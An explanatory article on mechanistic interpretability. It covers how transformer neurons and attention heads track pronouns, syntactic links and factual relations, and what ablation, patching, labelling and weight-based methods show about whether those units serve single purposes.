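# Neurons and attention heads that track pronouns, syntax boundaries and factual relations, and the evidence that they share functions

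## How neurons and attention heads work, and what it means to say one tracks something

Large language models are neural networks that predict text one piece at a time. Each contains many thousands of small components, some of which respond to punctuation or grammar. For example, one is active inside quotation marks, and another connects a pronoun with the name it stands for. Others respond to factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of these internal parts and what they compute. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count work from the 1980s as part of the field's history. In 2015 and 2016, after similar studies of image models, researchers inspected single neurons in recurrent networks, an older design that reads text step by step. They found neurons that tracked quotes, brackets, line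 lengths, negation and syntactic structure, though nobody had explicitly taught the networks to do this.

Finding out what such a neuron does is harder than finding out what it responds to. A neuron that is active whenever the input is a question about the capital of Ireland may store the answer, or it may just pass on an answer computed elsewhere in the model, possibly doing the same for many unrelated questions. Telling these possibilities apart requires some knowledge of how the model works.

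### Tokens and the residual stream

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019). It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, and keeps one running vector for each token position from then on. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream.

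The model is a stack of layers, and each layer has two blocks: an attention block and then a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which many papers call the feed-forward block. Each block reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Nothing overwrites the stream. A later block can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

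After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with one output vector for each token in the vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the matching entries and add up. The result is that token's score, or logit. A function called softmax then exponentiates all the scores and divides each by their total, which gives the probabilities for the next token. Because the stream is a sum, every score is a sum as well, and one can ask how much any single part added to it. (Most papers leave a rescaling step, layer normalisation, out of the formulas, as these do.)

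### What a neuron detects and writes

An MLP neuron consists of a fixed key vector k, which determines what it detects, and a fixed value vector v, which determines what it writes. The neuron takes the dot product of k with the stream x and applies a nonlinear function f to get its activation, m = f(k · x). It then adds m × v to the stream. With the simplest f, called ReLU, a negative dot product gives an activation of zero, so the neuron writes nothing.

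In a simplified example, the stream has three numbers instead of 768, and the first is high when the sentence has a plural subject. A neuron has k = (1, −1, 0.5) and v = (0, 0.4, −0.2). In the plural case, where x = (2, 0, 1), the dot product is 2.5 and the neuron adds 2.5 × v = (0, 1, −0.5). Where x = (0, 2, 1), the dot product is −1.5, so the neuron adds nothing. If "are" has the output vector (0, 1, 0) and "is" has (0, −1, 0), then in the plural case the neuron raises the score of "are" by 1 and lowers the score of "is" by 1. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so the odds of "are" against "is" rise by a factor of e², about 7.4.

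In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) showed that a neuron multiplies the unnormalised probability of a token by the exponential of m times the dot product of v with that token's output vector, where m is the neuron's activation and v is its value vector. The value vector is fixed after training, so the neuron's ranking of tokens is also fixed, and only the strength of its effect varies with the input. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, they found a value vector whose highest-ranked tokens included "Her", "She", "Their" and "His".

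Many newer models use gated neurons, which have a second detecting vector g. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the activation as SiLU(g · x) × (k · x), where SiLU is a smoothed ReLU. This product can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron writes the reverse of its value vector and lowers the scores of tokens it otherwise raises. A list of the tokens a gated neuron promotes therefore covers only half of what it can do.

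MLP neurons are a reasonable place to look for meaning because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, so rotating their activations would change the result. This doesn't guarantee that each neuron has only one meaning. A single coordinate of the residual stream isn't special in this way. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream, together with every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, suggest that this difference is why they could trace behaviour to far fewer units using neuron activations than using coordinates of the MLP's output.

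### Where a head reads and what it copies

A neuron works on one token position at a time. Attention heads move information between positions, and a transformer has many of them in each layer, all working in parallel and each adding its own result to the stream. For a head at position i, the formulas are:

weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

output(i) = sum over j of weight(i, j) × W_OV x_j

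The query q_i is a projection of the stream at the current position, the keys k_j are projections of the stream at the positions the head can read, and d is the dimension of these vectors. A head computes its keys from the text, whereas a neuron's key is fixed. The query-key part determines which positions the head reads, and the output-value part, the matrix W_OV, determines what it copies from them.

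In the text "Mary lost her", a head at the position of "her" might compute scaled dot products of 3 for "Mary", 0 for "lost" and 1 for "her" itself. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11. If W_OV maps the stream at "Mary" to (0, 2), at "lost" to (1, 0) and at "her" to (0, 0), the head adds roughly (0.04, 1.69) to the stream at "her", nearly all of it from "Mary".

The part of a head that determines where it reads is separable from the part that determines what it copies, and attention weights are evidence only of the first. A head that reliably reads from a pronoun's antecedent may copy the whole name or only its gender, and the weights look the same either way. Heads are also less separate from one another than the formulas suggest. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) explains that in Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, several heads share one set of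 key and value matrices while each keeps its own query and output matrices. Two neighbouring heads can therefore have half their weights in common.

### Pronouns, syntax and facts

A pronoun refers to the same thing as its antecedent, an expression elsewhere in the text. Dang and colleagues gave models openings such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", where "them" is a likely next word. They compared these with openings about "Mary and her bike", where "her" is the natural choice. A model that gets both right must carry some information about which of the people and things already mentioned form a group.

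Neurons and attention heads can also track two features of syntax. One is a boundary, such as the end of a clause or a quotation. The other is subject-verb agreement, where the difficulty is picking the right noun. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" takes "does" because the subject is "athlete", even though the plural "managers" is closer to the verb.

A fact can be written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). The subject is the entity the fact is about, whatever its grammatical role. A prompt gives the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the object. Unlike an antecedent or a plural ending, the object isn't in the prompt, so it must come from the model's weights. This raises the question of where the model stores facts, which doesn't arise in the same way for grammar.

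### Key-value memories and the fact cell

An MLP neuron's two vectors can be compared to the key and value in a lookup table: if the input matches the key, the neuron returns the value. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits the transformer's inventors with noticing this in 2017. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) took the first close look at what such a memory might contain in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, retrieved the 25 text openings that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to describe what the openings had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron in layer 13 responded to text that ended in a time range, and one in layer 10 responded to statements that someone or something belonged to a group. In the upper layers, the values tended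 to fit the keys. The token that a neuron's value ranked highest matched the actual next token of its strongest trigger up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) hypothesised that MLP memories store factual knowledge and that particular "knowledge neurons" express it. Their proposal allows several neurons to express one fact. The most extreme version of this idea would be a "fact cell", a neuron that stores one fact and does nothing else. Neuroscientists have long debated a similar idea, the grandmother cell, which would respond only to one's grandmother.

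The 2020 data already fit this strict version poorly. The students found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from that of every neuron in it. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and 43% of the inputs were shorter than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggested that individual neurons might "cache" very frequent patterns, so single-purpose memory cells are conceivable at least for stock phrases.

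### How researchers intervene

Most experiments on these units begin with a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the property under study. For example, "The parents" calls for "are", while "The parent" calls for "is". Researchers usually measure the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs and look for the units that change it.

To ablate a unit, or switch it off, an experimenter sets its activation to zero, or to its average over many texts, and measures how much worse the model performs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most units and may put the model in a state it never otherwise enters.

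Activation patching replaces a unit's activation on one input with its activation on another. To find the parts involved in locating a landmark, researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in", save the activations, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" and insert one saved activation at a time. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the patched unit carries information about the landmark. The pair of inputs determines which units the experiment can find. Patching from the Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would find units that carry the language but miss those that carry the place.

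Inserting an activation from the altered input into a normal run tests whether the normal activation is necessary for the behaviour, while doing the reverse tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different answers. For example, if either of two heads is sufficient, removing only one has no effect, so both look unnecessary. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" heads of this kind, which become active when an experimenter disables the usual head and in one study compensated for about 70% of the loss.

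Patching every unit of a large model separately takes a lot of computing time, so researchers often screen units with an attribution score first. In its simplest form, the score multiplies the change in a unit's activation between the two inputs by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to a small change in that activation. If the activation goes from 0.5 to 2.5 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is 0.8. This estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation, so it can be far from the effect of a real patch when the relationship is nonlinear.

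A circuit is the set of units, with the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. Arora and colleagues use two standard tests to check a proposed circuit. Ablating everything outside the circuit should leave the behaviour intact (faithfulness), and ablating the circuit itself should destroy it (completeness). For subject-verb agreement in the model Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 MLP neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests.

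### Five claims about one unit

Papers and commentary say that a unit "tracks", "encodes" or "represents" something, and the words cover at least five different claims about a unit and a property or fact X:

1. The unit's activity correlates with X.
2. The model needs the unit for X.
3. Changing the unit is enough to change X in the output.
4. The unit serves only X.
5. The unit stores X.

Correlations between neuron activations and properties of a text are easy to find, even in an untrained network. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, trained simple classifiers on the neuron activations of Llama 3.1 8B to predict properties of a text, such as its sentiment, and reached an accuracy of 0.876. The same test on a network with random weights gave 0.837. Even a neuron that responds strongly to a property may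 have no effect on the model's output, because a later layer can cancel what the neuron wrote. Interventions give stronger evidence, but Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, warn that an ablation that changes a behaviour shows only the effect of that ablation on the prompts tested, and that ablating other sets of units might have had the same effect.

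A hypothetical neuron, N, illustrates the gap. It sits in a late layer of a model that correctly completes "The capital of Ireland is". Earlier layers retrieve the capital and write a weak "Dublin" signal into the residual stream. N responds to this signal with an activation of 2 and adds 2 points to the score of "Dublin". On the matching prompt about England, the signal is absent, so N is inactive.

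| Prompt | State of N | Score of "Dublin" | Score of "London" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | active, 2 | 6.0 | 4.5 | Dublin |
| Ireland | ablated, 0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | London |
| England | inactive, 0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | London |
| England | patched, 2 | 5.5 | 5.0 | Dublin |

N's activity correlates with the model recalling that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. Removing N makes the model get this fact wrong, and patching in N's activity from a prompt about Ireland makes the model answer "Dublin" when asked for the capital of England. An experimenter could report these results truthfully and conclude that N is the neuron for the capital of Ireland.

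But suppose N also responds to an open bracket, and its value vector raises the score of the closing bracket as well as that of "Dublin". On the Irish prompt, the closing bracket starts too far behind for 2 extra points to matter, and the same is true of "Dublin" inside a parenthesis. N then helps with both predictions and is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things. An experiment that tested only capitals would not reveal this. AISafety.info, an introductory site, describes a real neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers checked whether it was detecting something that cats and cars share, such as sleekness, by looking for responses to other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, and found none. Some sharing of this sort is expected. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) notes that a network with more independent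 concepts than neurons can't give each concept a direction at right angles to all the others. Packing them in with overlaps is called superposition.

Showing that a unit serves only X would require testing it on everything else the model does. In practice, it can only be tested on a broad sample of text, so some doubt remains. Whether the unit stores a fact is a separate question. N's key vector matches the "Dublin" signal wherever it comes from, so a question about James Joyce's birthplace would also activate N. The earlier layers link Ireland to Dublin. If they were retrained to link Ireland to Cork, N would stop activating on the Irish prompt, even though its own weights hadn't changed.

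## Observing what units respond to, write and encode in their weights

Researchers can learn a lot about a unit without changing the model. They can record which positions a head attends to, collect the texts that activate a neuron most, or multiply out a unit's weights to see which tokens it promotes. These methods take little enough compute to run on every unit in a large model, and they produced many of the best-known examples of heads and neurons that track grammar.

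### Heads that link related words

Some of the earliest examples come from BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, so its heads can use the words on both sides of a given word. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) checked whether any of the 144 heads in the smaller version of BERT (12 in each of 12 layers) followed the grammatical links between words.

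Linguists draw these links by attaching each word to a parent. In "She sold the car", "car" attaches to "sold" as its direct object, and "the" attaches to "car". For each head and each word, Clark and colleagues counted the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction of the link. They checked these predictions against Wall Street Journal articles that already had the correct links marked.

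Many links between words can be predicted from position alone. For example, an article usually comes just before its noun. The baseline for each relation is therefore the accuracy of the best fixed-offset rule, such as "pick the next word" or "pick the word two places back". In the table, head 8-10 means head 10 in layer 8.

| Link | Best head | Accuracy | Fixed-offset baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
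| Determiner to noun ("the" to "car") | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to verb ("car" to "sold") | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary to verb ("was" to "sold") | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Possessive to noun ("her" to "car") | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Preposition to its object ("in" to "town") | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Adjective to noun ("old" to "car") | 4-10 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Noun to noun in a compound ("car" to "park") | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
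| Subject to verb ("she" to "sold") | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All links together | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The direct-object head more than doubles the baseline accuracy, while the best head for compounds does no better than picking the next word. Head 4-10 also has the top score for ordinary auxiliaries, as in "will sell", so it leads on four relations in all. In each of them the dependent word tends to come shortly before its parent, so the accuracies fit either a head that does four jobs or one that does a single job of finding the word that a modifier leads up to.

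No single attention head in BERT parsed whole sentences well. The best one linked 34.5% of words to the right parent, compared with 26.3% for always picking the next word. Clark and colleagues then trained a small classifier to combine the attention weights of all the heads, using word vectors to help decide which heads to rely on, and it linked 77% of words correctly. BERT's attention as a whole therefore contains much more information about syntax than any one head does.

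With 144 heads to choose from, some might match a relation by luck. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) checked this by running a similar test on a network with random weights. The study used the larger BERT, with 384 heads, and ignored the direction of each link. For direct objects, the best trained head scored 86.4%, the best fixed offset 40.5%, and the best head in the random network 12.9%. For subjects, the figures were 60.7%, 40.4% and 16.8%. These gaps are too large for luck to explain. For adjectives, though, the trained model scored 84.0%, not far above the fixed offset's 78.7%.

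Htut and colleagues also built a complete parse tree from each head's weights. Even with the correct root word supplied, the trees were only slightly better than a simple chain in which each word attaches to its neighbour. They concluded that some heads specialise in particular links between words, but no single head parses whole sentences.

### A head for antecedents, and what attention leaves out

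Clark and colleagues ran a similar test on coreference, the task of linking an expression to an earlier one that refers to the same thing. Head 5-4 put its largest weight on a correct antecedent 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest earlier mention was correct 27% of the time, choosing the nearest one with the same main word was correct 52% of the time, and a rule-based system that also checked number, gender and person was correct 69% of the time.

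Head 5-4 seems to link repeated mentions in general, including pronouns. It scored 64% on pronouns, compared with 29% for the nearest-mention rule, and it also scored 73% on proper names and 58% on other nouns.

A model can give a token a large attention weight but make little use of it. BERT's input has a separator token at the end of each piece of text, and in layers 6 to 10 more than half of all attention goes to these separators. Evenly spread attention would give them about 1/64. Clark and colleagues calculated how much small changes to each attention weight would change the model's error, and from layer 5 onwards the effect was close to zero for attention to separators. They suggest that heads attend to the separator when their function doesn't apply. In the direct-object head, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator, which fits this idea.

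The same caution applies to the heads in the table. Head 8-10 reliably attends from a verb's object to the verb, but the weights don't show what it copies from the verb or whether any later layer depends on it.

### Labelling neurons from their strongest examples

An MLP neuron has no attention pattern to inspect, so researchers usually start from the texts that activate it most. Geva and colleagues had graduate students read such texts for 160 neurons, but doing this for every neuron in a model would take far too long. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write and score a label for every neuron in GPT-2, though the company called the labels imperfect.

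Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, refined the method and applied it to all 458,752 MLP neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of chats and web pages, and keep the excerpts with the neuron's most extreme activations. Neurons in this model are gated and can have large negative activations, so each one gets a positive set and a negative set.
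2. Mark the tokens where the activation is high, show 10 to 20 excerpts to a language model, and have it suggest what they have in common. Repeat this to get 25 candidate labels.
3. Give each label to a second model, the simulator, which uses it to predict the neuron's activation on every token of some new excerpts.
4. Calculate the correlation between predicted and real activations, and keep the label with the highest score.

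For one neuron in the last layer, candidate labels about capital letters and technical terms scored between 0.01 and 0.28, while "word fragments" such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB" scored 0.86. The final labels averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for labels that people wrote for a subset of the neurons. One neuron with paired labels has strong positive activations on phrases such as "eastern Sierra" and "east coast", and strong negative ones on places in the Pacific Northwest.

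Arora and colleagues used these labels to examine neurons in a circuit for subject-verb agreement, in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". Neuron 11158 in layer 30 (L30/N11158) had the highest attribution score in their list, at the position just before the verb. Its positive examples are mostly the English pronoun "it", and its negative examples are Russian nouns and pronouns. L18/N11717, which contributes at the subject noun, has a negative label that lists "he", "it", "she" and "one" and a positive label that lists verbs such as "stands" and "calls". Both lists consist of third-person singular forms, which fits an agreement circuit, although this connection isn't stated in the label.

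Other labels miss the relevant property. Arora and colleagues read the examples themselves and found that L19/N12056 has negative activations on plural subjects in English, such as "they" and "The most common types", but its automatic label mentions only references to objects or concepts. L30/N13476 is labeled as responding to the names of scholars, though it is active at the end of joined names, such as "Chen and Sandino", which take a plural verb. The human readings are more useful, but the readers already knew that the neurons came from an agreement task, and someone who expects to find grammatical number in the excerpts is more likely to find it.

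Models other than Llama also have units of this kind. Boleda's (2025) review, *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, lists a coordinate of RoBERTa's residual stream that responds to verbs in the simple past and another that responds to the present continuous. It also describes an MLP neuron in GPT-2 that raises the scores of question words such as "which" and "where". Some grammatical neurons, including one that responds to negation, reappear when researchers retrain the same model from a different starting point. Boleda takes such cases as evidence that language models handle grammar in a nearly discrete way, with small parts that each deal with one piece of information. Her definition allows other parts to deal with the same information too, so it is weaker than the idea that only one cell represents a concept.

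### What the strongest examples hide

The top 20 excerpts from billions of tokens are a very unusual sample of a neuron's activity. Choi and colleagues noticed that some neurons with high attribution scores had activations well below this extreme, where the labels might not apply. Their scoring method doesn't detect this problem because it tests each neuron on the 20 strongest excerpts from new text and only 5 random ones.

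Correlation also tends to give high scores to labels that are too broad, as researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI lab, point out. Suppose a unit responds to the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" wrongly predicts activity wherever "stop" appears without one of those words before it, but it can still score well if most of the test excerpts contain "don't stop" or "won't stop".

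One neuron's label misses its role in addition. Arora and colleagues gave Llama all 10,000 sums of two numbers between 0 and 99 and calculated attribution scores for its MLP neurons. In 99.9% of random pairings of a sum that ends in 1 with a sum that doesn't, L21/N10677 had a higher score on the one that ends in 1. The neuron is labeled as responding to the word "and" before lists. That may well be true of its strongest activations in chats and web pages, but it would be hard to guess from those texts that the neuron has anything to do with the last digit of a sum.

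A unit's apparent meaning can change completely with the text used to study it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied coordinates of BERT's final residual-stream vector at the token that opens every text. In Quora data, the sentences with the highest values on coordinate 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, the top sentences described people taking documents, cards or radios out of bags and pockets. Someone who saw only one of these datasets would have had grounds to label the coordinate confidently. Across four datasets, the coordinates had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

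Two annotators then looked for patterns in the sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets came from single coordinates. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from single coordinates, in 14% of the randomly chosen sets, and in 82% of the sets from random directions, which mix all 768 coordinates in arbitrary proportions. So a clear pattern was not evidence that a coordinate was special. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, which is why the pattern changes from one dataset to the next.

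Some trends were more general. For example, the word "quick" became steadily rarer in Quora questions as one coordinate increased. Between 23% and 30% of the tested pairs of coordinate and word showed such a steady trend within a single dataset, but only 7.4% did so in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

This result is weaker evidence against MLP neurons than it may appear. Single coordinates of the residual stream aren't special in the way MLP neurons are, so there was little reason to expect them to beat random directions. Dependence on the dataset is a problem for both coordinates and neurons, since any label is based on some collection of text.

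### Counting a neuron's meanings

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) allows a neuron to have several labels instead of one. GPT-4o described each neuron's strongest examples and split the descriptions into single conditions, and a clustering algorithm grouped the conditions with similar meanings. Each group got its own label, which GPT-4o revised up to five times to improve its score. In the four layers of Llama 3.1 8B that were tested, MLP neurons had between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings on average, compared with between 2.2 and 2.5 in the smaller models Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

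These numbers can count closely related meanings separately. One neuron in layer 5 of Llama responds to American college towns such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. NeuronScope gives it three meanings: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and towns anywhere in the world. Another neuron has six meanings that all concern computer code, including the "#" that opens a comment and the "+" that marks an added line. Each neuron's meanings are narrower and wider versions of one theme, unlike the cat faces and car fronts in the image model. Liu and colleagues also picked the 200 neurons in each layer that were active most often, which probably respond to a broader range of inputs than most.

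In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) gave BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B texts with known classes, such as positive and negative film reviews or four types of news. They ranked coordinates of the residual stream, which they call neurons, by their activation on each class. In GPT-2, the top 30% for positive reviews and the top 30% for negative reviews shared more than 60% of their members, whereas two unrelated selections of that size would share about 30%. Part of the excess may arise because a coordinate that is large on all text ranks highly for every class.

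Their more interesting finding is that a shared coordinate often has a different typical activation for each class. On news stories in Llama, one coordinate's activations formed a bell curve for each topic, each centred on a different value. Stories near the middle of the technology curve were about microchips. Those near the upper edge mixed technology with business, and those near the lower edge mixed it with sport or world news. If this holds generally, the concept a coordinate stands for depends on how large its activation is, so it can't be labelled with a single concept.

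Haider and colleagues tested the idea by setting coordinates to zero only when their activation fell within the range typical of one class, and comparing this with setting them to zero on every input. For news topics in GPT-2, the two methods reduced accuracy on the target class by 85 and 87 percentage points. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 6 points with ranges and by 16 points without them, so the size of the activation carries information about the class.

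However, the ranges overlap considerably. Applying the same method to 14 categories of encyclopedia article in Llama lowered accuracy on the other categories by 66 points even with ranges, compared with 91 points without. These experiments changed 30% to 50% of a layer's coordinates at once and concerned broad topics, so they can't establish how a single pronoun or number neuron works.

### Reading a head's output as votes

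A label based on activations describes what a unit responds to. Researchers can also examine what it adds to the scores of the possible next tokens. For a head, they can divide this effect further, by the positions it reads. For a head at the last position i, the contribution to the score of token t is:

contribution(t) = sum over j of weight(i, j) × (W_OV x_j · u_t)

Here u_t is the output vector of token t, and each term in the sum comes from one earlier word. Each head's contribution raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others. This method is called direct logit attribution.

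Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used it to study how Pythia 2.8B, an open model, completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". For each relation, they divided the votes for the correct answer into those from the subject ("The Colosseum") and those from the words for the relation ("is in the country of"). They called a head a subject head if its votes from the subject were on average more than ten times its votes from the relation, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise.

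Subject heads promote things associated with the subject, whatever the question. One of them promotes "basketball" even when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from. Some subject heads are narrow. Head 17 in layer 22, for example, extracts basketball but no other sport. It is about the closest these results come to a single-concept head, yet it is used for every basketball player the model has information about. Head 2 in layer 17 is broader and extracts countries, currencies and cities.

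Relation heads promote many answers of the right type, such as a range of countries, largely regardless of the subject. The same head can serve different relations, as head 31 in layer 13 does for sports and countries. Mixed heads use both the subject and the relation. The MLP blocks at the last position also promote many answers of the right type, but they do not promote the correct one more than the others.

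An example with invented numbers shows how these parts can produce a fact together. Suppose that only two heads matter and only three answers are possible.

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Relation head | 2.0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Sum | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

On its own, the subject head would make the model answer "Rome", with a probability of 59% against 36% for "Italy". The relation head alone would make it answer "Spain" by the same margin. Adding the two heads' contributions gives "Italy" a probability of 69%. Neither head ranks "Italy" first, but it is the only answer that both promote. Chughtai and colleagues compare this with testing whether a number is divisible by 6 by giving it one point if it is divisible by 2 and another if it is divisible by 3, then accepting only numbers with more than 1.5 points.

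In this example, removing either head would make the model get the fact wrong, so an ablation would identify both as essential for knowing where the Colosseum is. But the relation head has no information about the Colosseum. The subject head passes on information specific to the Colosseum, but it reads this from the residual stream at the subject's last token, where earlier MLP layers have already added information about the subject. Its output shows that it extracts the fact, but not where the model stores it.

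Votes measure only a unit's direct effect on the output, but a head can also affect it indirectly by changing what later layers do. Chughtai and colleagues therefore patched the strongest relation heads to test their claim that these heads don't depend on the subject. The model's performance didn't fall on average, which supports the claim, though preliminary results suggest that the claim is less true of larger models. They also used a small set of handwritten prompts, limited to facts for which the correct answer was among the model's top ten predictions.

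### Scoring heads from their weights alone

Every method so far depends on the texts that someone chose to run. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, avoid this with a method called MAPS, which never runs the model. It asks what a head would promote if it read a given token and nothing else. To find out, they multiply three matrices:

M = E × W × U

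E contains the input vectors of all tokens, W is the head's output-value matrix, and U contains the output vectors of all tokens. Their product has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row "France" and column "Paris" is how much the head would add to the score of "Paris" if it attended only to "France". For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each head has 2.5 billion entries.

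The test for whether a head implements a relation uses a list of pairs such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo). A pair passes if the second token is among the highest entries in the first token's row, usually the top 10, or the top 25 for Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary. The head's score is the share of pairs that pass, so if the capital makes the top 10 for 15 of 60 countries, the score is 25%. A head counts as implementing the relation if it scores at least 15%, a threshold chosen partly by comparison with random heads.

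Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations in six models. The relations included factual ones, such as country to capital, and grammatical ones, such as noun to pronoun and verb to past tense. They then compared the scores with what heads wrote when the model read short prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation over all heads was 0.85 for capitals and 0.79 for pronouns. It was much lower for some other relations, such as linking a work to its location (0.45) and a word to its last letter (0.36).

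MAPS does not analyze the query-key part of a head, so it shows what the head would do with a token but not when it would attend to that token. It also covers only relations between pairs of tokens, and it finds little in early layers, where the residual stream may not yet correspond to output words.

The most useful result on whether heads have a single purpose is how many of them implement different kinds of relation. Elhelo and Geva sorted their relations into four categories: knowledge, language, translation and simple operations such as copying. Among heads that implemented at least one relation, those with relations from more than one category made up 38% in GPT-2 XL, 29% in Phi-2, 20% in two Pythia models and 11% in two Llama 3.1 models. Larger models appear to have more specialised heads, although the smaller Llama model has the same share as the 70-billion-parameter one. Elhelo and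 Geva suggest that this may be because of Llama's design, in which several heads share key and value matrices.

These percentages probably underestimate sharing. A head that handles both capitals and languages counts as having one category, and 20 relations are a tiny sample of what a head might do. Elhelo and Geva also used MAPS to check heads in two smaller GPT-2 models that earlier researchers had identified as copying names or retrieving capitals. MAPS confirmed all of those functions and found additional ones for every head. It also found 25 more heads in GPT-2 small and 46 more in GPT-2 medium that perform similar operations. So many heads implement a typical relation to different degrees, and many of those heads also do other things.

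Elhelo and Geva then removed heads to test whether their scores predicted the model's behaviour. In Pythia 12B, setting the output of the top heads for capitals to zero reduced accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%, while removing the same number of random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on other relations barely changed, from 89% to 90%. Removing the top noun-to-pronoun heads reduced accuracy on that task from 88% to 46%, and on others only from 90% to 88%. Removing the heads for comparatives, such as "fast" to "faster", had a less specific effect. Accuracy on comparatives fell from 91% to 20%, but accuracy on other relations also fell, from 92% to 63%, even though those relations shared few top heads with comparatives. The tests removed up to 150 heads at a time, so they confirm that MAPS finds groups of heads that matter for a relation, but they don't show that the model needs any particular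 head.

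## Switching units off: grammar, gender and factual relations

Some of the strongest evidence for single-purpose units comes from an older kind of model, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). This is a recurrent network in which each unit carries a value from one word to the next, and gates control when that value can change. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) found that two "number units" were mostly responsible for agreement between a verb and a distant subject.

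Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) describe and extend the test in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They checked whether an English network with 1,300 units preferred "smiles" to "smile" after reading openings such as "The boy near the car". They then set each unit to zero in turn and repeated the test. Removing one unit brought accuracy down towards chance for singular subjects only, and removing another did the same for plural subjects only. No other unit had a comparable effect.

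In the intact network, a number unit's input gate opens at the subject and then closes until the verb, so a noun in between can't overwrite the stored number. "Syntax units", whose activity follows the structure of the sentence, partly control the number units. Other units also carry number, but they switch to the number of each new noun or verb. These units are enough for sentences like "The boy gracefully smiles", which is why agreement over short distances survived the ablations.

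The 2020 study repeated the test on 20 Italian networks that differed only in their random starting point. Removing just two units reduced average accuracy to chance when a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb. Removing more pushed it below chance, so the networks seem to fall back on the singular. In 19 of the 20, the most important unit stored number the same way as in English, and in seven of these it encoded both singular and plural, with opposite signs. Gender agreement between a noun and a distant adjective depended on almost as few units, and accuracy fell close to chance without the top three.

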